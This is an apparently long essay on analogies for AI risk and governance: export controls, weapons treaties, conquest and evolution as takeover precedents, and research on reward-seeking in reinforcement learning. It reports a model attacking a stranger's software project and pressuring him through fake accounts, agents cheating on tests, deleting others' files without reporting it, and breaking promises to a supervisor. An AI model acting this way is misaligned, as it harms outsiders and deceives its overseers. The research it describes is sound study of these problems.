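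In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon turned up abroad, and the US government opened a criminal investigation into whether he had exported a munition without a license. MIT Press then published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, so that anyone overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government dropped the investigation in 1996 without charging him.

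The rules were also failing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had sued because the government wanted him to register as an arms dealer before he published an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. By 2000 the government had removed most of the restrictions.

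*The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, a blog post from after the release of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, draws the usual lesson that governments cannot suppress published code and only handicap their own companies by trying. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* similarly says that "you can't create export controls on mathematics".

Vermeer's history supports about half of this. The controls probably did slow the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the determined users who worried the government most got it anyway. American software companies lost sales to foreign ones. The weakened versions stayed in use long after the rules had gone, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes they had caused. Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends on controlling software or model weights.

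However, an imperfect control might be more useful for AI than it was for encryption. The government was trying to keep encryption from foreign spies and organized criminals, who had the skill to find it anyway. With AI, much of the worry is about people who could not make a weapon unaided, and an obstacle is most likely to stop such people. AI is also much harder to rebuild. A good programmer who had read the published mathematics could write something like PGP, but not a leading AI model.

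The more serious objection is that encryption mainly protects the people who use it. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it cannot break into a bank, and long keys give the defender an overwhelming advantage. A capable AI model can find holes in a network both for people who want to repair them and for people who want to break in. *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* answers that this was always true of security tools, and that restricting them mostly hurts the people who make repairs. That may well be right about software, but it does not address biology, where defenders cannot quickly fix the human body's vulnerabilities.

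The US government tried export controls on AI models themselves in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government lifted the controls three weeks later, but Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back* reports that Mythos returned only to about a hundred vetted American organizations.

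Corgea, a software security company, sees the episode as a repeat of the fight over encryption, but it concedes that a restriction on an AI model is easier to enforce when the developer runs the model on its own servers. The order took effect almost at once, which would have been impossible for an order about PGP or downloaded weights. But it also did harm similar to that caused by the restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. An article in Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust among foreign customers, and a Japanese laboratory soon advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls".

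### A ban with inspectors and a ban without

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germs as weapons. It has no inspectors. Members report annually on their own laboratories, and three full-time staff provide administrative support. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, set up an organization that routinely inspects members. If one country accuses another of cheating, inspectors can arrive at twelve hours' notice, and the accused country may not refuse them.

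*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it. From 1973 its secret program, Biopreparat, employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it ready for loading on intercontinental missiles. Other governments learned how big the program was only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Five Soviet scientists had joined the consensus at Asilomar a month before the treaty took effect, but that consensus did not stop their government.

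By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. Other members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the UN Security Council, and hardly anyone has been held accountable for the attacks.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an agreement on AI will need strong verification. That is sensible, but the chemical and biological weapons treaties are an imperfect test of it. Syria used its chemical weapons on people, and an attack is much harder to hide than a stockpile. Chemistry is also easier to inspect than biology. An army needs tons of nerve gas and a large plant to make it, while the tanks in a vaccine factory can grow anthrax. When the United States rejected a plan for biological inspections in 2001, its ambassador argued that a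 violator could still hide the work at sites it didn't have to declare. AI resembles biology here because a data center training a harmless model looks from outside much like one training a dangerous model.

Wasil and colleagues also examined two nuclear agreements and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Several of the five agreements give extra influence to the countries with the most advanced technology, and some offer benefits to members, such as help with peaceful uses of chemistry. The inspecting bodies can report a violation, but they depend on governments to punish it. Most of the agreements have had trouble keeping up with new technology. Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, so Russia has been able to block updates to the control lists since it invaded Ukraine. A list of dangerous AI abilities would soon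 be out of date if every member had to approve changes.

### Controlling people and purchases

Biologists have ways of controlling dangerous work without restricting the underlying science. Textbooks explain how anthrax kills, but an American laboratory that keeps live anthrax must register with the government, which also vets the people who will handle it. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Professional habits support these rules, because a biologist who sees a colleague doing something reckless knows whom to tell. Nuclear control concentrates on guarding the material, and open-source software has almost no gatekeepers, so neither offers much experience with this kind of control.

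The checks also work whether an AI model is open or closed, because someone who gets the recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot still has to buy the ingredients. Vermeer recommends something like the biologists' approach for AI that is cheap to develop but dangerous. Trusted bodies such as the National Academies would help companies and researchers agree on rules, though he admits that they may never do so.

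Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls that do not work and relying more on the firms that provide access to AI models. This could also cover some uses of open-weight models, since people who lack the hardware to run a large model have to rent that hardware from a company that can ask who they are and what they are doing. A criminal who owns enough chips avoids those questions. A supplier may still refuse to sell him what he needs to grow anthrax, but the only other thing he needs to break into a hospital's computers is an internet connection.

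## The view that AI is like a new species or a rival people

People who compare AI with a new species expect that some future system will pursue goals that nobody meant to give it. The comparisons with bombs, operating systems and electric motors assume that a person decides what the AI does, and vetting customers and checking purchases helps only if that is true. If a system does pursue unintended goals, the relevant history is what happened when one group of intelligent beings met a more capable one, which has often gone badly for the less capable group.

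### Gorillas and conquistadors

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans could stay in charge of a world that contained machines much more intelligent than themselves. He calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. Few people ever wished gorillas harm, but farmers wanted the land, and humans were better at planning and at working together in large numbers.

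Gorillas had no control over how humans evolved, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system and can test it before deciding whether to release it. Russell relies on this difference when he proposes machines that are unsure what people want and therefore defer to them. His comparison shows what could happen if a far more capable machine had goals that conflicted with ours, but it gives no reason to think anyone will build one.

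Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2020 that a much smaller gap in ability might be enough for a takeover. His essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports from the Persian Gulf to Malacca and gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean's trade. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with somewhat better technology and more cunning can occasionally conquer a large region, even if it knows little about the region and is divided by infighting.

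Historians would add that most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were Cortés's local allies, and that smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Kokotajlo can answer that an AI might also be good at turning groups of people against each other, and that Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him. But all three of these expeditions succeeded. They are enough to support the word "occasionally", but estimating the odds requires counting failures too, such as the expedition Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528, which only four of about 300 men survived.

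The conquistadors also came for gold and land, and the comparison assumes that an AI would likewise want something that brought it into conflict with people. The usual argument for this assumption comes from human evolution.

### The argument from evolution

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have made this argument for years, most recently in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

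1. Natural selection favored genes that left more copies of themselves, mostly through surviving offspring.
2. It produced creatures that want sweet food, sex and status. In ancestral conditions these wants usually led to offspring, but hardly anyone wants to spread their genes for its own sake.
3. The difference mattered little until humans became capable enough to invent contraception and artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the wants without serving the purpose that selection gave them.
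4. Training also works on results. It adjusts an AI model's weights according to how good the outputs look, and nobody writes goals into the model.
5. The model may therefore acquire aims that merely went along with good behavior during training. Once it is capable enough, it may find other ways to satisfy them.

Unlike most comparisons between AI and something older, this one includes an explanation of how AI could become a rival. An AI model that behaves well in training might be trying to help, to please whoever grades it, or to finish the task by any means. These motives can all produce the same good results, so the grades alone may not distinguish them.

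Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to the third step, which treats humanity as one system that evolution trained on the savanna and then moved to the city. No modern person grew up on the ancestral savanna. Each brain learns throughout life from its own experience, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. A child learns to like ice cream by eating it and enjoying it, for example. Pope thinks one person's lifetime learning is a better comparison for training an AI model. The lesson for developers is then to be careful about what they reward, which sounds much more manageable.

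Soares and Yudkowsky's supporters can accept that the runs are separate, because the mismatch arises earlier. Selection shaped the genes that built the sense of taste, which rewards a child for eating sugar. That reward was an imperfect stand-in for reproductive success in both runs. AI developers also train with stand-ins for what they want, such as a grader's score. Some people also did move from one setting to the other, such as the millions of women who grew up before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 and started taking it as adults. AI models fit the pattern of training in one setting and then operating in another even better, because their weights usually stay fixed after release.

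Pope's objection is more effective against Soares's stronger claim, that an AI's abilities will leap forward and its good behavior will fail at the same moment. Pope attributes the leap in human abilities to culture, which let each generation start from what earlier ones had learned. AI models already learn from that store of knowledge, so human history gives little reason to expect them to repeat the leap.

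The evolution argument is also weak evidence of how likely the bad outcome is. Unlike natural selection, dog breeders checked what their animals wanted, and they mostly got friendly dogs. Matthew Barnett therefore asks why people compare AI with a chimpanzee raised by humans and not with a golden retriever. Developers can check their models too, though a model may be better than a dog at recognizing when it is being tested.

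### Intelligence and agency

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak is sure that somebody will eventually build an AI best thought of as an individual creature, but he doubts that most powerful AI systems will be like that. Intelligence and agency (the pursuit of one's own goals) evolved together in humans, but engineers may be able to build one without the other. For example, a system that only proved theorems on request would be very intelligent but would not be a rival to people.

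Barak is right that a system can be intelligent without being an agent, but whether AI systems are agents depends on what companies choose to build. Customers will pay more for a system that completes a week's work by itself than for one that answers questions. To do that work, the system has to keep pursuing a goal despite many obstacles, though the goal may still be the customer's.

Barak also objects that the species comparison treats intelligence as one quantity. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', so people imagine an AI three times "bigger" than a human brain ruling over us as we rule over chimpanzees. A single rating can rank chess players well, but no similar ranking exists even for mathematicians, because each of the best can prove theorems that others can't. Barak therefore expects a long period in which AI and humans are each better at different things.

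He gives a rough formula for its length. If the hardest human skill takes 10<sup>X</sup> times as much compute to match as the easiest, the period lasts about 7X years. This assumes that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, as in Moore's law, so that each factor of ten takes nearly seven years. Developers have increased compute much faster than this by spending more, so the period could be a good deal shorter.

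Kokotajlo's cases weaken this objection. The Spaniards in Mexico won with an advantage over the Aztecs in only a few skills, and they depended on local people for food, guides and interpreters. Barak's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly surpass people in every skill, but people could lose control without that happening.

### What AI systems have done against instructions

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people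 and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

During the attempt, Mythos 5 had described the stranger as a simulated character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this explained its behaviour. They replayed the episode in a simulation and added up to 16 statements to the model's summary of its earlier work, saying that the stranger was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With about four such statements, the model usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements.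 When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

When asked whether the stranger was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. The most common was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. Every bad reason the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is hard to establish. They hypothesize that training rewarded finished tasks and so favored models whose reasoning justified finishing.

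If that is correct, it is a modest example of what the evolution argument predicts, since the developers wanted acceptable work but training partly rewarded completion. The evidence is indirect, because AISI did not have the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Other models did similar things. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 in none. Newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, which may be why they behaved better. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might have behaved better in a real network.

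Milder rule-breaking is common. AISI found cheating in all its capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models in cybersecurity tests. The models did not always admit to cheating when asked. AISI cautioned that such behavior does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

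The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. The first and third rates below come from Gray Swan, and the others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

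| AI model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and two models from the same company differ almost eightfold. This counts against the idea that AI is one species with one nature. Cheating seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains each model, so developers can probably reduce it.

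Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) takes its title from a common reason for worrying about such small offenses. Some support comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave worse. Still, an agent that deletes a colleague's file may be far from wanting to get rid of its colleagues.

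### How much these cases reveal about goals

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has counted the cases in which agents respected the user's intention.

After Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found no other case as severe. Serious incidents were extremely rare in these transcripts, but most of them probably gave the model neither the opportunity nor a reason to attack anyone. AISI tests models "under deliberately permissive conditions", as its *Incident Report* puts it,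 and Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. A company deciding how much freedom to give an agent should pay more attention to AISI's figure. Anthropic's search may also have missed something, since the company used Claude to review the suspicious transcripts, and a model's false reasons for thinking its conduct harmless can mislead a reviewer.

Mythos 5 pursued a goal in an ordinary sense. When one route failed it tried others, and in AISI's simulated scenarios the reasons it gave for not completing an attack were mostly practical obstacles. A more capable model would meet fewer of those. But the testers had assigned the goal, and nothing in the account suggests that the model had any goals after the exercise ended. A rival people has lasting goals of its own. Cortés sailed for Mexico after the governor of Cuba had withdrawn his commission, whereas an explicit instruction stopped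 Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs.

So far, the evidence suggests that AI systems are more like reckless contractors than an invading army. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so when a system works unsupervised for weeks. The evidence also doesn't settle whether longer tasks and further training will produce aims that outlast a single assignment.

### The charge of escaping every reference class

Some critics say that believers in dangerous superintelligence have made their view impossible to test, because they answer every past case by saying that superintelligence is different. If a critic points out that earlier technologies ran into bottlenecks, believers reply that a superintelligence would find a way around them. If the critic says that real minds rarely pursue one goal and ignore everything else, believers reply that a sufficiently intelligent one might. The critics think this explains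 why people who know the same facts can put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or at 50%. They add that abstract arguments about unprecedented events have a poor record, and that historians still disagree about the causes of past events even when they have full archives.

Believers reply that some events are unprecedented. In 1935, no single bomb had ever destroyed a city, and this was no evidence about what a chain reaction could do. History can help estimate how fast businesses will adopt AI, but it is less useful for judging whether AI could do all mental work, because electricity and television had no means of doing it. The critics' "poor record" is also a reference class, and a loose one, much like the blogger taw's class of beliefs in the coming of a new world.

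This reply keeps open the possibility of an unprecedented disaster but provides no evidence that one is coming. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, physicists who took the idea seriously could point to measurements of the neutrons released when uranium splits. People who say that superintelligence will be different need to say which difference matters and what they would expect to observe if they were wrong. For example, they might predict that models will break more rules as they become more capable, even when the models do not suspect a test.

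Proponents of this view also have to treat history consistently. Someone who dismisses the comparison with electricity because AI is unlike anything before needs a reason to accept gorillas and conquistadors as precedents. They can answer that gorillas and Aztecs faced beings with goals, while factory owners adopting electricity did not, but whether advanced AI will have goals of its own is the point in dispute. Similarly, if Mythos 5's attacks are evidence about future AI, so are the runs in which Opus 5.5 attacked nobody, and both need the same allowance for the possibility that the model knew it was being watched.

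## The view that explanatory models should replace analogies

Some researchers want people to argue about how AI works rather than what it resembles. AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this case in January 2024. He had collected comparisons by well-known people, including Stuart Russell's to a superior alien species, Geoffrey Hinton's to nuclear war and Joe Carlsmith's to an engineered virus, and he disliked most of them.

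Barnett complains that people offer analogies as explanations and then treat them as evidence. They choose an analogy for the picture it evokes, and the picture is so detailed that listeners think somebody knows how future AI will behave, when nobody does. His best example comes from an interview in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between training a powerful AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not used a golden retriever for the comparison instead.

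He granted that the chimpanzee example is enough to show that a careful upbringing can fail. But it gives no reason to think that failure is likely, and a listener who pictures the chimpanzee will probably conclude that it is. People have bred dogs for friendliness over thousands of years but have only tamed individual chimpanzees. Choosing between the two comparisons requires knowing which traits AI training favors, and anyone who knows that no longer needs either comparison.

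Barnett also thought people judged analogies by uneven standards. Cotra had rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps because programmers wrote Google Maps line by line, and nobody writes an AI model that way. Barnett agreed with her but wanted people to examine the chimpanzee analogy just as strictly. In his experience, readers of AI risk forums objected much more when he compared AI to domestic animals than when he compared it to aliens.

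Boaz Barak took a milder view in 2023 in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*. He calls modern AI fundamentally new and thinks a comparison can at best fit one aspect of it, or one type of system used in one way. He uses metaphors when teaching, but he objects to articles that say AI will certainly cause some outcome because it is just like some earlier technology.

One of Barak's targets is the "stochastic parrot", a name critics gave language models because they thought the models only stitched together phrases from their training text. Barak accepts that training rewards a kind of parroting, but tests the analogy by comparing two sizes of GPT-3, an early language model. The larger model gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 17.7%, and the smaller one about 14%, so the larger was a slightly better parrot. On three-digit subtraction, however, the larger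 model scored 94.2% and the smaller one 9.2%, a gap that nobody who thought of them as parrots would have predicted.

Barak treats his own favorite comparison the same way. He thinks AI training is more like human learning than like statistics. People learn better when easy lessons come before hard ones, so he expected the same of AI models. As of 2023, he had not seen a convincing demonstration of this, but the comparison was still useful because it gave him a specific claim to check.

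### Taking an analogy apart

Suppose somebody says, "AI is like a nuclear weapon, so nobody should release its weights." That person probably believes three things about the AI model in question:

1. One user could cause mass harm with it.
2. No defense against that harm exists.
3. Nobody could undo the release.

Testers can check the claim about mass harm directly. They could train the refusals out of the model, as a determined user would, and give it to people with little experience of biology, while a comparison group had only a search engine. Both groups would try to grow and handle a harmless virus in a real laboratory, and the testers would count how many succeeded. For cyberattacks, they could measure how far the model gets by itself in attacking a copy of a hospital's network. If the model adds little in both tests, the comparison with the bomb no longer supports keeping the weights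 private. The company might still worry about fraud, but fraud calls for much milder precautions. The company would have to repeat the tests for its next model.

Whether a defense exists depends mostly on how long defenders need. The company could lend the model to the maintainers of important programs for a few months, then record how many of the faults it finds are repaired and how many users install the repairs. For a virus, the comparable measure is how long it takes to develop a vaccine and get it to people. If a defense exists but is slow, the conclusion changes from "never release the weights" to "wait until the defenders have finished". The answer could differ between software and biology. Because a company cannot reliably remove one ability from a finished model, it has to base its decision on the worse of the two answers.

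The claim that nobody could undo the release is almost certainly true of weights that anyone can download. A company can check by withdrawing an old model and looking for copies on other sites. Permanence alone doesn't justify secrecy, since nobody can recall a published novel either. But it means the company can't reverse the release if it misjudged harm or defense, so it needs stronger evidence on both before it publishes. The claim is false for a model that stays on the company's servers, so the company can offer access on weaker evidence.

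Breaking the comparison into its parts also reveals the easily missed assumption that the release would add much marginal risk. Publishing the design of the atomic bomb in 1945 would have done so. The company can check whether releasing its AI model would too by running the same tests on the best open-weight models already available.

The decision would still require judgment even with these measurements. The laboratory trial might find that the model raised novices' success rate from 2% to 4%, and reasonable people would disagree about whether that increase was too large. But the adviser who started by comparing AI to nuclear weapons and the one who started by comparing it to Linux would now be arguing about a trial result, and a larger trial could show that one of them was wrong.

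### Whether AI models learn to please their graders

The comparisons with chimpanzees and conquistadors are about what an AI system will pursue when nobody is directing it, which is harder to measure. Researchers have begun with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards, and they cannot tell which from high scores alone.

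In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this tendency, called reward-seeking, from the older problem of reward-hacking. In a well-known example of reward-hacking, an AI system with no concept of a grader learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles. A reward-seeking model may behave well. For example, it might consider faking the results of a programming test but write honest code because it concludes that a grader would probably catch the fake. Meinke expects such a model to misbehave once it predicts that no grader is present or that the grader is easy to fool.

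Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to tell the two motives apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Their method has four steps:

1. Make two identical copies of a model.
2. Have another AI model write thousands of false documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. For one copy, the documents say that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer double ones. For the other copy, they say the reverse.
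3. Train each copy on its own documents, about 9,200 of them, until it treats the claims as things it knows.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses single quotation marks.

The preference is deliberately trivial, since neither kind of quotation mark is better. The documents describe opposite preferences for the grader and users because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it. Højmark and colleagues did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve them or realize it was being tested.

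Let *R* be the share of answers with single quotation marks. The researchers calculate

log-odds gap = logit *R*(grader wants single, users want double) − logit *R*(grader wants double, users want single),

where logit *R* = log(*R* / (1 − *R*)). If the two copies used single marks 80% and 50% of the time, the gap would be about 1.4. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm makes it easier to see an effect when the model already uses one style almost all the time.

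To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader. That is plausible, but it leaves some doubt about how well the method identifies a model that does put users first.

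They then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. This suggests that the later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing the documents.

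Another experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said that the grader rewarded either finishing the task or being honest, and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
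|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 9% should worry developers as much as the 87%. When the late version believed its grader valued honesty, it kept its promise more reliably than the early version. A developer who tested it under those conditions would have concluded that further training had made it more honest. The late version also reacted more strongly than the early one in a second scenario, where it had an incentive to falsify a report to regulators.

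Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests gave a similar result. On one coding habit, the gap in the grader's favor averaged 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

The versions of o3 in these experiments had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the product OpenAI sold. Most of the tasks involved programming, and in two of the four main sets the increase was smaller and less certain. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favored one side.

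The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or OpenAI's run may have been unusual in some way. Meinke, a co-author of the original study, writes that today's models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues list other signs of reward-seeking in models from several developers, but the Olmo 3 result is a reason to be less confident than Meinke is.

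### Why a trait spreads during training

The experiments on o3 measured an increase in reward-seeking but did not explain it. An essay called *Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical explanation. It divides a model's attempts into those in which the model reasons about its reward and those in which it just does the task. Suppose the first kind makes up a share *p* of all attempts and earns an average score *s*, while the second kind earns *l*. The essay's equations resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

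d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*).

If reasoning about reward earns higher scores, it spreads, but slowly while it is rare. If the difference in scores stays the same, it spreads about 25 times as fast when it appears in 50% of attempts as when it appears in 1%.

*Physics of RL* adds that a model gets better at each approach with practice, and that what it learns on one kind of task partly carries over to others. A trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless elsewhere, but working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task. The essay therefore predicts that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. Even if the model almost never reasons about reward at first, enough variety should make this its dominant approach. The rarer such reasoning is to begin with, the more variety this takes.

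The prediction depends on some generous assumptions. Reasoning about reward has to improve scores on average and carry over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The equations also assume that getting better at the task does nothing for a model that reasons about reward, which the essay describes as probably unrealistic. One reader noted that the equations ignore the resources such reasoning uses. A model that has to learn the task anyway might do better to learn only the task.

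In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains that the framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It aims to identify which pressures spread unwanted traits, so that developers can address the cause. The researchers checked the framework on several training setups. They hope measurements will give researchers common ground on a subject now dominated by qualitative arguments.

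*Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes a model more sensitive to the grader. A developer could test this by training several copies of a model with equal compute but different numbers of task types, then applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to each copy. If the copies trained on more task types were no more sensitive to the grader, the prediction would be wrong, at least for that kind of model. If the prediction is right, developers have a problem, because they also use varied training to make models more capable.

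Researchers still have to decide which traits to count, and they may overlook an important one. Knowing why a trait spreads in training also doesn't tell them what a model with that trait will do in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the field lacks a principled understanding of this. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how the agents' behavior carried over.

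### What defenders of analogies reply

Many of Barnett's readers asked what he would use instead of analogies. One commenter said that nobody had a working theory of how even current language models think, let alone future ones, and that Barnett's own forecast was only a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Barnett had given no explicit explanatory model for the forecast, so the commenter thought it rested on informal reasoning, which is itself full of metaphor. The commenter called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Another commenter noticed that Barnett had described AIs as "born directly into our society", which makes readers think of children. Barnett answered that he had labeled the passage as deliberately evocative, and that he could criticize analogies without having a detailed explanatory model of his own.

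The commenter was right about the state of knowledge in 2024, and the objection is still a good one. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", which is why the organization has turned toward theory. The resulting work describes current training methods, so applying it to a superintelligence assumes that developers will build one with similar methods. But extrapolating a trend is better than most analogies, because a trend has several measured points and yields a prediction for next year that can turn out wrong, whereas nobody can say by what date the comparison with a chimpanzee should have come true.

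Explanatory models depend on precedent too. The replicator equation comes from biology, and *Physics of RL* is based on the hope that a few large-scale quantities will turn out to govern training, as they govern many systems in physics. This borrowing does little harm because the equation still has to fit measurements of AI training, regardless of its success in biology. One commenter proposed using all analogies this way, to find ideas worth checking but never to prove them.

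Another commenter thought that critics focus too much on the things being compared and too little on the point of the comparison. If someone compares a language model to a mattress to make a narrow point, objecting that you cannot sleep on a language model does not rebut that point. By the same reasoning, listing differences between AI and nuclear weapons does not refute an argument that compares them unless the critic shows that one of those differences affects the conclusion.

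Barnett's critics also disagreed with him about which comparisons mislead people most. One argued that comparing AI to aliens is fairly safe because it reminds listeners that nobody knows what is coming, whereas comparing future AI with today's chatbots encourages people to assume that familiar patterns will continue. Barnett replied that "alien" makes many people think of Hollywood invaders who want to exterminate humanity. Either could be right, depending on the audience, but neither had asked listeners how they understood these comparisons.

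The most practical objection is that people new to the subject may need analogies. A commenter challenged Barnett to produce an argument about AI risk that used no analogies but was still short and vivid enough for the public, and he did not have one. Few voters will read an equation about the spread of traits. But an explanatory model can also supply a picture. Someone describing the experiments on o3 might compare o3 to a student who learns whatever the examiner gives marks for and forgets it after the exam. This is an analogy too, but the speaker can explain that in both cases a score determines what gets reinforced, and can point to an experiment if the listener doubts it.

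One proposed rule ranks analogies below both reference classes and explanatory models. This is a good default, but it ignores how good each individual argument is. An explanatory model with half a dozen unmeasured quantities may predict worse than a plain base rate, and an analogy with a known cause, such as the student and the examiner, is better than a reference class as loose as "beliefs in the coming of a new world". The rule works better as a requirement that speakers explain why they have nothing better than an analogy. Relying on an analogy is still justified for the question of what a superintelligence would want, but not for whether a chatbot can help a novice grow a virus, because somebody can run the trial.

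## Can AI be limited by controlling chips, as bombs are by controlling uranium?

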